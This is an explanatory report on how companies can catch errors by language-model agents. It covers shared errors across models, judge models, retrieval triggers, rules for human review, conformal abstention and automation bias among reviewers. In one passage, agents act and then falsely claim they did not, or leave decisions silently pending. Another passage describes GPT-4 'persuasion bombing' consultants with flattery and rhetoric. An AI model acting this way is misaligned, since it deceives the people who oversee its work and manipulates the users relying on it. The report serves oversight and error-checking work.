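| Share of the first model's errors that disagreement exposes | 93% | 64% |

When the models share errors, they agree more often, which makes the check look better than it is, even though more than a third of the first model's errors go unnoticed.

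*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60 percent of the time on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. This figure is based on 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, two models that were both wrong agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent if they had picked at random.

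Using models from different companies did little to reduce shared errors. After allowing for accuracy, two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer only about 2 percentage points more often on HELM than two from different companies. Accuracy mattered more, and more accurate models had more errors in common. Models with different names can also be closely related. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking them.

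*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models got wrong. On some of them, every model chose the same wrong option. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, since good models would then be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer. But such mistakes seem unlikely to explain most of the agreement on the two leaderboards.

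Multiple-choice tests may still exaggerate how often models share errors on ordinary questions, because they offer only a few wrong answers to choose from. When models wrote their own short answers in experiments by Tan and colleagues, a larger second model seldom shared the first model's self-consistent errors.

### Voting, judging and debate

Voting extends the comparison to several models. In Manrique and colleagues' test, 15 models averaged about 75 percent on 305 multiple-choice questions, and their majority vote was right on 84.3 percent. If their errors had been independent, a majority of 15 such models would have been right about 98 percent of the time. But models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. Counting the weakest models equally with the strongest presumably lowered the vote's accuracy too. Gemini 3.1 Pro alone scored 90.5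 percent, so a law firm would have done better to use only that model.

At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but it was hard to know which one. Checking a source can often settle this when counting votes can't because most of the models share a misconception.

The second model can instead judge the first model's answer, but its own mistakes can make its judgments wrong. Kim and colleagues simulated judges that marked an answer correct when it matched their own. Every judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because it approved the wrong answers it shared with them, and underestimated the accuracy of stronger ones. The overestimates were larger for models from the judge's own company or family. Kim and colleagues recommend using known answers to measure the error for each pair of judge and model.

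With small models, the results can be worse than chance. In Cherif's tests, some methods, including semantic entropy and using a model as a judge, tended to rank responses backwards.

A judge model does better with a reliable answer to compare against. Manrique and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 an answer written by a legal expert for each question. Its ranking of the 15 models closely matched the human experts' ranking, but it was much stricter, rating 8.8 percent of the answers useful to a practising lawyer, compared with 41.8 percent for the humans. A company that used this judge to decide which answers to send would withhold about four in five of the useful ones.

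GPT-5.4 was also one of the models it judged, which makes its 90.3 percent for correct citations harder to trust. The researchers found no favouritism in its overall scores, and it judged its own answers more harshly than most others'. But a strict judge can still miss errors that it also makes when answering. If GPT-5.4 wrongly treats an article of a statute as covering some situation, it may cite the article and then approve the citation. Giving the judge the text of the article would address this better than choosing a stricter judge.

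The judge also needs to be asked whether the answer is correct. The same study used another automatic score to measure how directly an answer addressed the question. Every model scored well, averaging between 0.73 and 0.82, but across 11,055 answers this score had almost no correlation with correctness (0.08, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). A judge asked whether a reply is relevant and helpful will probably approve a clear, polite email about a policy that doesn't exist.

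In a debate, models criticise one another's answers and may revise their own, or two of them argue for different answers before a judge. This can bring out evidence that a simple vote would ignore. If one model quotes the current returns policy, the others have a reason to revise their answers. But if all of them accept the 60-day rule, none will object to it. If neither argument cites a source, the judge may prefer the more fluent one.

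A second model that sees the refund agent's whole trajectory may well accept the 60-day rule from the plan. It is more likely to catch the error if it is given only the question about the returns period and has to answer it independently. If it could also consult the current policy page, it would be doing a source check.

### Using uncertainty to decide when to retrieve

Checking every claim against a source takes time and money, so some systems retrieve documents only when an answer seems uncertain. Pesaranghader and Li suggest using the model's stated confidence to decide. In their example, a model predicts with a confidence of 0.65 that the Bank of Canada will raise interest rates, and the software treats this as low enough to look for evidence before showing the answer. Software can also use semantic entropy, searching only if the score is above a threshold, then adding what it finds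 to the context and having the model answer again.

The detection results allow a rough estimate of what this would gain. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers with 50 errors, semantic entropy at its 2024 accuracy flagged 31 wrong answers and 190 right ones. If a lookup corrects 80 percent of the errors it reaches, looking up all 1,000 answers would correct 40 errors. Looking up only the 221 flagged answers would correct about 25. At the lower accuracy in OpenHalDet, looking up only the flagged answers would correct about 15.

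Lookups can also cause errors, because irrelevant documents can mislead a model that would otherwise have answered correctly. If that happened to 2 percent of right answers, looking up everything would create 19 new errors, and looking up only the flagged answers would create about 4. Each policy would then remove a net 21 errors. So looking up only the flagged answers could work as well as looking up everything if the search is unreliable, but with a better search, looking up everything would remove more errors.

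The bigger problem is the amount of computation semantic entropy requires. Drawing ten answers to each of 1,000 questions takes 10,000 generations and saves 779 lookups, or about 13 generations for each lookup saved. That could be worthwhile if a lookup means searching several legal databases and having a large model read the results, but it makes no sense for the returns policy, which the software can read from a single page every time. A signal that takes less computation, such as token probability or a probe on the model's internal state, would be easier to justify as a trigger. Cherif reports that a related idea, choosing a cheaper or more expensive detector according to the question, cut costs by a factor of about 1.7 with little loss of quality, though his software did not decide when to retrieve.

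A system that retrieves sources only when the model is unsure will seldom check errors the model repeats consistently, whatever uncertainty signal it uses. A company should therefore always check the claims behind costly actions and rely on uncertainty triggers only for the rest. The refund agent should read the current policy before every payment, even if the model answers "60 days" in all ten samples.

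## Deciding when a person must review

The refund agent's software can look up the returns period, but there may be no record of whether a shop clerk promised a particular customer 60 days, so someone at the shop has to decide that case. A review trigger is a rule that stops an agent and sends its answer or action to a person. A person's time costs far more than a lookup, so a good trigger selects the cases where review prevents the most harm.

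### A rule for when review pays

Let p be the chance that the agent's answer or action is wrong, L the loss if it goes ahead anyway, d the chance that a reviewer catches the error, and c the cost of the review. Without review, the expected loss is p × L. Review prevents a share d of that loss, so it is worth its cost when

p × L × d > c

Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of being wrong about a payment (p = 0.02), a reviewer catches 70% of errors (d = 0.7) and each review costs $15 (c). Before subtracting that cost, reviewing a payment that could lose $5,000 saves $70 on average, while reviewing one that could lose $20 saves 28 cents. Review is worth its cost when the possible loss is above about $1,070. Doubt alone is a poor reason for review, because even if the agent had a 50% chance of being wrong about the $20 payment, a $15 review would save only $7 on average.

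The rule leaves out the harm that reviewers do when they overturn right answers. If they overturn a share f of the right answers they see, and each such mistake costs M, the rule becomes

p × L × d − (1 − p) × f × M > c

When 2 percent of answers are wrong, reviewers see 49 right answers for every wrong one, so even a small f, the share of right answers they overturn, matters. If blocking a correct payment (M) costs as much as making a wrong one (L), review does more harm than good once f exceeds 1.4 percent, even if reviewers' time is free. But M is often much smaller than L, because a customer who is wrongly refused a refund can complain and still get it.

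Review also takes time. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, say that an agent's questions cause interruption and delay, and lose users' trust if it asks too much. A company can add an estimate of these effects to c, but the delay depends on what else is waiting for the same reviewer. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, prove that when several agents share one person, no ranking that scores each agent's question separately always gives the best order.

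Suppose, for example, that a reviewer answers one question an hour. Agent A's task costs $3 for each hour it stays unfinished, but A has two hours of other work to do while it waits. Agent B's task costs $1 an hour, and B can do nothing until it gets an answer. The reviewer should answer B first, for a total cost of $7 instead of $8, because A can keep working in the meantime. If a third agent identical to A joins the queue, the reviewer should answer B last, for a total of $15 instead of the $16 it would cost to answer B first.

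Wang and colleagues simulated a method that estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. On average, it cost 18 to 31 percent less than three common rules, but it assumes that the person's answers are always correct. A cruder approach is to raise c when the queue is long. Wang and colleagues cite OpenTable, a restaurant-booking company that can adjust its customer-service agents' escalation thresholds when it is short of staff.

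### Triggers and how they fail

A company rarely knows p for a single case, so it relies on signs that the case is doubtful or dangerous, such as high semantic entropy. Semantic entropy misses errors that the model repeats, and it also sends reviewers good answers when a question has several. Simpler uncertainty scores are weak too. Oh and colleagues found that most did little better than guessing on whole runs of τ²-bench.

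Disagreement between two models can expose an error that one of them makes repeatedly, but not an error that both make. It also stops the agent when only the second model is wrong.

Whether a claim fails a source check depends on the source, not on how confident the model is. An outdated source will let false claims through, and an incomplete one will leave reviewers with many true claims to check.

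A company can also list high-stakes topics, such as drug doses or threats of legal action, and have a person review every case that involves one. Models recognise some of these topics themselves. Artsi and colleagues describe a study in which all five models tested recommended consulting an ethics committee about withdrawing life-sustaining treatment from a patient with no surrogate. But a list will miss requests that don't look dangerous. A customer who tells a pharmacy's order bot that her new tablets "make everything spin" may be describing a side effect without using any word on the list.

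For irreversible actions, the software can pause every call to a tool that pays money or deletes data until a person reviews it. This puts the review at the last moment when it can still prevent harm. The trigger fails if the company misjudges what a tool does. The agent shouldn't decide which actions are reversible, since it can misjudge them too, as the PocketOS agent did. The trigger also misses harm done by words alone, unless the company treats every email as irreversible and has staff read them all.

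A random audit sends reviewers a fixed share of cases, whether or not they show warning signs. It stops few errors directly. If reviewers audit 2 percent of answers and catch 70 percent of the errors in them, they stop 1.4 percent of all errors. The audit is useful because it measures how many errors the other triggers miss. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) points out that when a system accepts a model's answer, it gets no label showing whether the answer was right. A company that reviews only flagged answers therefore learns about the rest only from complaints.

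Audits matter most for confident errors. A self-consistent error has a semantic entropy of about 0, so a threshold low enough to flag it would flag every answer. If the software also uses the model's confidence to estimate p, it will not send these errors for review. With p at 0.001, reviewing a $5,000 payment costs $15 and appears to save only $3.50. If an audit shows that 0.8 percent of such confident answers are wrong, the review saves $28. Source checks, topic lists and pauses before irreversible actions can stop confident errors because they don't depend on the model's uncertainty.

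### How many flagged answers are wrong

Because most answers are right, even a good detector flags more right answers than wrong ones. The table shows the results for 10,000 answers, of which 3 percent are wrong, when a detector flags 80 percent of the wrong answers and 20 percent of the right ones.

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 240 | 1,940 | 2,180 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 7,760 | 7,820 |
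| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Only 11 percent of the flagged answers are wrong. If reviewers catch 70 percent of those, they stop 168 of the 300 errors and miss 72. The detector doesn't flag the other 60. If reviewers also overturn 3 percent of the right answers they see, they create 58 new errors. This detector is more accurate than semantic entropy was in the 2024 tests. With semantic entropy's accuracy and the same number of false alarms, reviewers would stop about 130 errors instead of 168.

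At $15 each, the 2,180 reviews of flagged answers cost $32,700, or about $195 for each error stopped. Reviewing the unflagged answers as well would stop 42 more errors at about $2,790 each. The company should therefore review only the flagged answers if an error would cost between $195 and $2,790. It should review no answers if an error would cost less than that, and all of them if it would cost more.

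By the same figures, a random sample of 100 unflagged answers has only about an even chance of containing an error, so an audit needs a larger sample. A sample of 500 would contain about four errors, and reviewers would find about three of them.

The 70 percent catch rate may also be too high for flagged answers. *Fail Fast, or Ask* (2025) warns of an "accuracy drag": if people and models find the same cases hard, people make more mistakes on the cases that a model hands over. If reviewers caught 50 percent of flagged errors, they would stop 120.

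Software can sometimes reduce the number of answers a person must review. Kazeev and Ustyuzhanin had DeepSeek-V3.2 attempt each science olympiad problem five times, then used their score, based on the pattern of the model's reasoning, to set aside poor attempts. This raised the success rate from 58 to 68 percent. The method can't help if every attempt contains the same mistake.

### Setting a threshold on labelled cases

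To set a threshold for a detector, a company collects past cases, has staff label each answer right or wrong, and counts how many wrong answers would have gone out at each threshold. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) shows how to do this with a guarantee. One version of its score takes the model's temperature-zero answer, draws ten more at temperature 0.9, and counts how many match it. Unlike semantic entropy, this score applies to the specific answer the user would receive.

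The table gives invented results for 500 labelled cases, 25 of them wrong.

| Matches needed to send the answer | Answers sent | Wrong answers sent | (Wrong sent + 1) / 501 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 25 | 5.2% |
| 4 | 470 | 19 | 4.0% |
| 6 | 430 | 13 | 2.8% |
| 8 | 380 | 9 | 2.0% |
| 10 | 290 | 5 | 1.2% |

With n labelled cases and a target α, the method picks the lowest threshold for which

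(wrong answers sent + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

For a target of 2 percent, the company would require eight matches and hold back 120 of the 500 answers. The added 1 stands for the next case. Nobody has labelled it yet, so the method assumes the worst case, in which the answer is wrong and the software sends it. If the next case is equally likely to be any of the 501, the chance that its answer is both wrong and sent is at most 10 in 501, or just under 2 percent.

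That argument holds only if the cases are exchangeable, meaning that any order of the labelled cases and the new one is equally likely. Cases drawn independently from the same pool of questions are exchangeable. The argument holds regardless of how the model works or how good the score is, although a poor score will hold back more answers. But exchangeability fails when the company changes its model or its returns policy, or when customers start asking about something new. It would also fail if the company labelled answers to single questions and then applied the threshold to claims made late in an agent's run, where the earlier text affects the samples. In all these situations, the company needs new labels.

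The guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the software declines, so the error rate among the answers sent can be higher. In the example, 9 of the 380 answers sent are wrong, or 2.4 percent. The guarantee also holds only on average over possible sets of labelled cases, so a company with an unlucky set could exceed the target. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also describe stricter versions that hold with a chosen probability. For 95 percent confidence of staying under 2 percent, an exact calculation would allow only four wrong answers among the 500 instead of nine.

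As the paper acknowledges, no version can find errors that the model repeats in every sample. In the table, all ten samples agreed on five wrong answers. The software therefore cannot meet a target of 1 percent unless it sends nothing.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested the method on Gemini Pro, an early Google model. For questions about schedules, they used 3,200 labelled cases and a target of wrong answers to at most 10 percent of questions. A variant of the match count held back 11.7 percent of answers and let through wrong answers to 8.2 percent of questions. A threshold on the answer's log-probability let through wrong answers to 8.4 percent of questions but held back 21.9 percent of answers. On trivia questions with short answers, the two scores did about equally well.

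The labels must also be accurate, because the guarantee covers only the errors that the grading finds. In a sample of 100 answers to the schedule questions, grading by word overlap (F1) made 45 mistakes, while a language model comparing the answers made 4. In an appendix, *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024) extends the method to choose the grading threshold and the abstention threshold together from one labelled set.

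### Taking the reviewer's accuracy into account

A threshold on the model's score ignores whether the reviewer would do any better. In learning to defer, a system learns from past cases whether the model or a person should decide each new one. If the model's chance of being right on a case is m and the person's is h, the system hands the case over when

(h − m) × L > c

For instance, if the model is 70 percent likely to read a blurred receipt correctly and a clerk is 65 percent likely to, the system leaves the receipt to the model. A threshold of 80 percent would send it to the clerk. When the person checks the model's answer instead of starting from scratch, and corrects every error they catch, h − m equals p × d − (1 − p) × f. This is the review rule with both kinds of mistake treated as equally bad.

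Most work on learning to defer treats the person's accuracy as fixed, although tiredness and bias can change it over a day. Mou and Wynn (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, feed a record of the person's recent right and wrong decisions into the part of the system that chooses who decides. They report better deferral decisions than earlier methods in image classification, medical diagnosis and hate speech detection. A company using this method would need to check which recent decisions were right, perhaps by mixing cases with known answers into the reviewers' queue.

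The model's accuracy is hard to learn because only reviewed cases yield labels. The method in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* starts from a pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy, so it sends more cases to people at first and learns from their answers. It also accounts for the length of the reviewers' queue.

*Fail Fast, or Ask* calls it impractical to adapt a very large rented model to a particular reviewer, and suggests choosing reviewers to suit the model instead. For example, a company whose agent is weak on tax questions would send those questions to an accountant. The paper's experiment does not test this suggestion, because it assumes the reviewer is always right.

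Handing a case over completely can also waste what the model knows. In an example from *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025), the model sees one relevant fact and the expert sees another. The model and the expert are each right half the time on their own, so it makes no difference which one decides, but a predictor that uses both facts does better. In the refund case, the agent has the delivery date and the clerk remembers the promise. The clerk should see the date before deciding, or tell the agent about the promise and let it continue.

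### Agents that stop to ask

An agent can also ask for help without an outside trigger. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a tool for asking the user questions, and Codex and Cursor have interactive modes. Recent tests suggest that agents often fail to ask when they should, and that many of their questions are unnecessary or come too late.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. The tasks in each pair differed by one change, such as a missing detail or a broken tool, that made it wrong to go ahead. On average, the models correctly handled 80.6 percent of the tasks where they should act, but only 59.1 percent of those where they should refuse or ask. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5 percent of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored nearly the same. The test did not include newer models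 such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which may do better.

The models were no more careful before actions that changed something than before writing a report. Seven cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6 percent of the runs where they should have stopped, the agents acted and then claimed that they had not. In another 17.8 percent, they did not act but also did not clearly refuse or ask, so nobody would know that a decision was pending. A review trigger should therefore be based on the record of tool calls rather than the agent's own account.

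Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, measured both agents' needless questions and their failures to ask necessary ones. They removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks, and gave the agents a tool for asking a simulated person. Most of the gaps became apparent only after the agent started work. In the table, "solved" means that the agent solved the task at least once in three attempts.

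| Model and task | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that addressed a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, databases | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, databases | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, databases | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4, programming | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, programming | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% |
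| Claude Opus 4.6, programming | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% |

By this measure, between about half and three-quarters of the questions were needless. The measure may be a little harsh, because it also counts sensible questions about anything other than the planned gaps as needless. Success rates were low partly because an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. An agent that finds each of four gaps 60 percent of the time will find all four only 13 percent of the time.

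Agents did better in tests by Pu and colleagues, who removed one or two pieces of information from the instructions. With two pieces missing, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 39 percent of tool-use tasks without asking questions and 81 percent when it could ask. A gap in the instructions is probably easier to notice than one that emerges halfway through the work. Training can also help. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for finding gaps without asking needless questions, and it then solved more tasks.

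An agent can ask a good question too late for the answer to help. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, gave agents the missing information at fixed points in a run, whether or not they had asked for it. The table shows the share of short tool-use tasks that agents solved at least once in three attempts, for tasks with an unclear goal and tasks with an unspecified data source.

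| When the agent got the information | Unclear goal | Unspecified data source |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

On code-repair tasks with an unclear goal, an answer given 90 percent of the way through still raised success from 46 to 71 percent. Gulati and colleagues conclude that asking after the midpoint is worse than never asking, which is too strong given this result and the small groups behind their figures.

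In a separate test, three models decided for themselves when to ask questions. Each model did 100 runs across seven office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent of its runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43 percent of the way through a run, and Claude asked halfway through. In the tool-use tasks, answers about the goal helped most when they came much earlier.

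A company can have its agent confirm the goal with the user before it starts. That would not have helped with the false 60-day rule, because the refund agent had no sign that anything was missing and so no reason to ask. The software has to pause the agent before the payment.

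## How often human reviewers catch the errors

The estimates of the value of review assumed that reviewers catch 70 percent of the errors in the output they review. In experiments where people received wrong advice that seemed to come from a computer, they usually caught fewer than half of the errors. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, and researchers first described it in aviation.

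### Experiments with wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. According to the review, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, which the researchers had in fact simulated. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

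Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested 359 people at the University of Pennsylvania on seven reasoning problems in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. A third worked alone. The rest could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to give the right answer to some problems, chosen at random, and a confident wrong answer to the others. This group opened the chat on about half of the problems. When the chatbot gave a wrong answer, they followed it 79.8 percent of the time.

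In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), the AI system made the errors itself. Each of 46 physicians in dermatology answered 16 exam-style questions alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. The physicians could then change their answers. The paper's counts add up to 736 decisions, with CORA right in 644 and wrong in 92.

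The table shows the share of correct final answers in these three studies and in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, which tested clinicians with a system that suggested diagnoses.

| Participants and task | Right advice | Wrong advice | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists, mammograms | 79.7% | 19.8% | not reported |
| Very experienced radiologists, mammograms | 82.3% | 45.5% | not reported |
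| Laboratory participants, reasoning problems | 71.0% | 31.5% | 45.8% |
| Physicians, dermatology questions | 89.6% | 33.7% | 70.8% |
| Clinicians, autism diagnosis | 62.5% | 40.0% | not reported |

If reviewers catch 34 percent of errors, as they did for the dermatology questions, a $15 review of a payment with a 2 percent chance of error is worth its cost only when the possible loss is above about $2,200. If they catch 70 percent, the threshold is about $1,070.

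People make mistakes without advice too, so the computer did not cause all the errors in the "wrong advice" column. Of the 92 questions that CORA got wrong, the physicians had answered 48 correctly before they saw its answer and 31 afterwards. In the reasoning experiment, wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points compared with working alone. Participants opened the chat on only 53 percent of the problems where it would mislead them, so if the chat had no effect on the other problems, it lowered accuracy by about 27 points where they did use it. The figure of 79.8 percent overstates the effect of the advice, because the wrong answer was the one people tend to think of first, and many would have given it anyway.

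Experience offers some protection, as the radiologists' results show, but training in AI is apparently not enough. In the randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, wrong recommendations from a language model lowered the diagnostic accuracy of physicians who had this training. Shaw and Nave found that participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while those who did better on a short intelligence test were less likely to. If the people who volunteer to review an agent's work are those who like AI most, they may therefore be the least suited to it.

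Automation bias may have less to do with machines than its name suggests. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made clinicians less accurate whichever label it had. Reviewers may be just as ready to approve a colleague's mistake as an agent's, though a colleague makes fewer mistakes in an hour.

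Reviewers can't rely on their own sense of doubt either. Participants with access to Shaw and Nave's chatbot rated their confidence at 77 percent on average, compared with 65 percent for those without it, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that the suppression occurs even when the advice is wrong and people are paid to be accurate. A clerk with AI advice may therefore approve a doubtful refund that they would otherwise have passed to a manager.

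### Arguing with the model

A reviewer who doubts an answer may ask the model to justify it. Researchers at MIT, Harvard and the University of Warwick studied what happened when consultants at Boston Consulting Group did this with GPT-4. The consultants had to analyse a fictional company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. Walsh reports in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* that the researchers logged 4,339 prompts from 72 consultants and classified the tactics in the model's replies.

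When a consultant questioned the recommendation, GPT-4 typically produced more statistics to support it. Its replies to further questions contained apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but the recommendation stayed the same. If the consultant continued, the replies mixed claims of credibility, logical argument and appeals to partnership. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

An abstract of Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives the number of consultants as 244, so the 72 may be only those who tried to validate the output. Neither account gives the number of consultants who accepted a recommendation they would otherwise have rejected, so the study describes the model's replies better than it measures their effect. The education researcher Stephen Downes also objects that the model was the GPT-4 of 2023, and he doubts that the task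 had a correct answer. If it didn't, GPT-4 may have been defending a reasonable choice.

Still, the advice that follows from the study is easy to adopt and doesn't depend on how persuasive the replies were. A model's justification of its answer is also generated text, and Zhang and colleagues found that a model may justify a mistake that it would identify as wrong in a fresh session. A reviewer who doubts the refund agent's 60-day rule should check the policy page instead of asking the agent.

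### Errors that reached courts and clients

The best-known failures of human review are court filings in which lawyers cited invented cases. In *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in June 2023, two lawyers had filed a submission citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court and the opposing side questioned the cases, the lawyers stood by them and supplied copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

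The French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin keeps a public list of such decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It grew from 149 entries in June 2025 to 690 in mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). The version from 17 May 2026 had 1,455 entries. By 10 October 2026 the list had 2,184, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. The list therefore grew by about three entries a day in the second half of 2025 and has grown by about five a day since then.

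By Vaquill's count, 885 of the 1,492 American entries involve people who represented themselves, and 587 involve lawyers. The list marks 116 of those 587 as having led to a professional sanction, so most of the entries are not sanctions against lawyers, although people often describe them that way. But the number of American entries involving lawyers has risen from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

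Each entry shows that somebody filed false material and somebody else noticed. It usually doesn't show whether the first person checked badly or didn't check at all, and a person without a lawyer may have had no practical way to check. The list also can't show how often review fails, because it leaves out invented cases that never led to a court decision, either because a lawyer removed them before filing or because the lawyer, the opponent and the judge all missed them.

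The number of filings with invented cases that reach a court can rise even as review improves. Suppose lawyers draft 1,000 such filings in one year and catch 80 percent of them, so 200 reach a court. The next year they draft 4,000 and catch 90 percent, so 400 reach a court, although the lawyers' failure rate has halved. To measure that rate, a researcher would have to look at drafts before anyone corrected them. Checking every citation in a random sample of filings would at least show how many errors get through.

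A comparison with error rates from before AI is also missing. An opinion article on Mondaq asks how often lawyers used to cite cases they had not fully read, and notes that professions have kept poor records of their ordinary error rates.

Deloitte's report for the Australian government shows that large organisations can miss the same kind of error. The report, which the government published in July 2025, reviewed the system that penalises welfare recipients who don't meet their obligations. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist. One was a book attributed to a law professor, on a subject he knew was outside her field. In October 2025, a corrected version removed the false references and an invented quotation attributed to a court judgment, and disclosed that Deloitte had used a tool based on GPT-4o. The report's recommendations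 stayed the same. Deloitte agreed to repay part of its fee of about A$440,000.

The report had presumably passed reviewers at Deloitte and in the department. Rudge had an advantage over them because he knew the literature well enough to notice that one title looked wrong. As with the court filings, nobody knows how many consultants' reports contain errors that no reader with that kind of knowledge has seen.

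In some fields, the total number of errors is known, so the share that reviewers catch can be calculated. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms in which a computer had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in a tenth of cases the patient received unnecessary drugs. So the clinicians caught about three-quarters of the errors, far more than participants in most experiments did. They were checking a familiar kind of result against a trace they could read themselves.

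### Why reviewers miss errors

Most of what a good agent produces is right, which makes its errors harder to catch. If 2 percent of answers are wrong, a reviewer has an even chance of seeing at least 34 correct answers before the first wrong one. Dratsch and colleagues used only ten correct answers to establish trust. A reviewer who approves everything will be right 98 percent of the time and may never hear about the errors. In the experiments with radiologists, physicians and laboratory participants, between an eighth and a half of the advice was wrong, so reviewers in ordinary work may well be less alert than those participants.

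Fluent wording hides errors, and reviewers' expectations can make them even harder to catch. Mondaq suggests that confirmation bias makes lawyers less inclined to look closely when they ask for cases that support an argument and get a plausible list.

A reviewer who handles 100 cases in an eight-hour day has less than five minutes for each. Shaw and Nave tested the effect of time pressure in a second experiment, in which some participants had 30 seconds per problem. These participants followed the chatbot's wrong answers about as often as those without a limit (72 percent and 75 percent of the time), but they were less likely to find the right answer themselves. When they consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer, they replaced it with the right one only 6 percent of the time, about 12 points less often than participants without the limit.

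Some answers also take far longer to check than others. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a machine more as its output becomes harder to verify. A clerk can look up a returns period in seconds, but a lawyer who spends 15 minutes on each of 30 cited cases needs seven and a half hours. That may be longer than writing the argument without AI would have taken. If the firm has already lowered its fee because AI was supposed to save time, the fee won't cover those hours.

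A thorough check can take as much work as producing the answer, while a quick one mostly confirms that the answer looks right. Human review helps a company most when answers are hard to produce but easy to verify, such as when an agent finds the one clause in a long contract that forbids a transfer. Even then, reading the clause confirms only that it exists, and the reviewer would have to read much more to establish that no other clause overrides it.

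### What makes reviewers more accurate

The strongest evidence from these experiments is for paying people to be accurate and telling them when they are wrong. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people, half received 20 cents and a chance to win $20 for each right answer, and learned after every problem whether they were right. They rejected 42 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 percent in the group without pay or feedback. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

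The reviewers still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. The experiment combined pay with feedback, so it is unclear which helped. The results come from short puzzles that people can solve in their heads, and would need to be confirmed with reviewers who have to look things up.

Reviewers in ordinary work can get immediate feedback only if somebody already knows the right answer. A company can arrange this by planting known errors in the queue. If 2 percent of real answers are wrong and the company adds three false answers to every 97 real ones, the share of wrong answers that reviewers see rises from 2 to about 5 percent. The software shows reviewers at once whether they caught a planted error, and it must keep planted errors from reaching customers.

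Planted errors also measure the catch rate, which a company otherwise has to guess. If reviewers find 70 out of 100, the true rate for errors of that kind probably lies between 60 and 79 percent. The result means little if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones. Changing "30 days" to "300 days" would test only whether the reviewer is paying attention, while a 60-day rule copied from last year's policy would test whether they opened the current one. Errors found by random audits are good ones to plant because the agent actually made them.

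Links to sources both help and mislead reviewers. Chanda and colleagues asked the physicians whether each passage that CORA cited supported its answer. For questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 93 percent of the time when most of them found at least one supporting citation and 66 percent otherwise, so reading the sources gave them useful information. When physicians were initially wrong and CORA was right, they adopted its answer in 77 percent of cases if they thought a citation supported it, and in 34 percent if they didn't.

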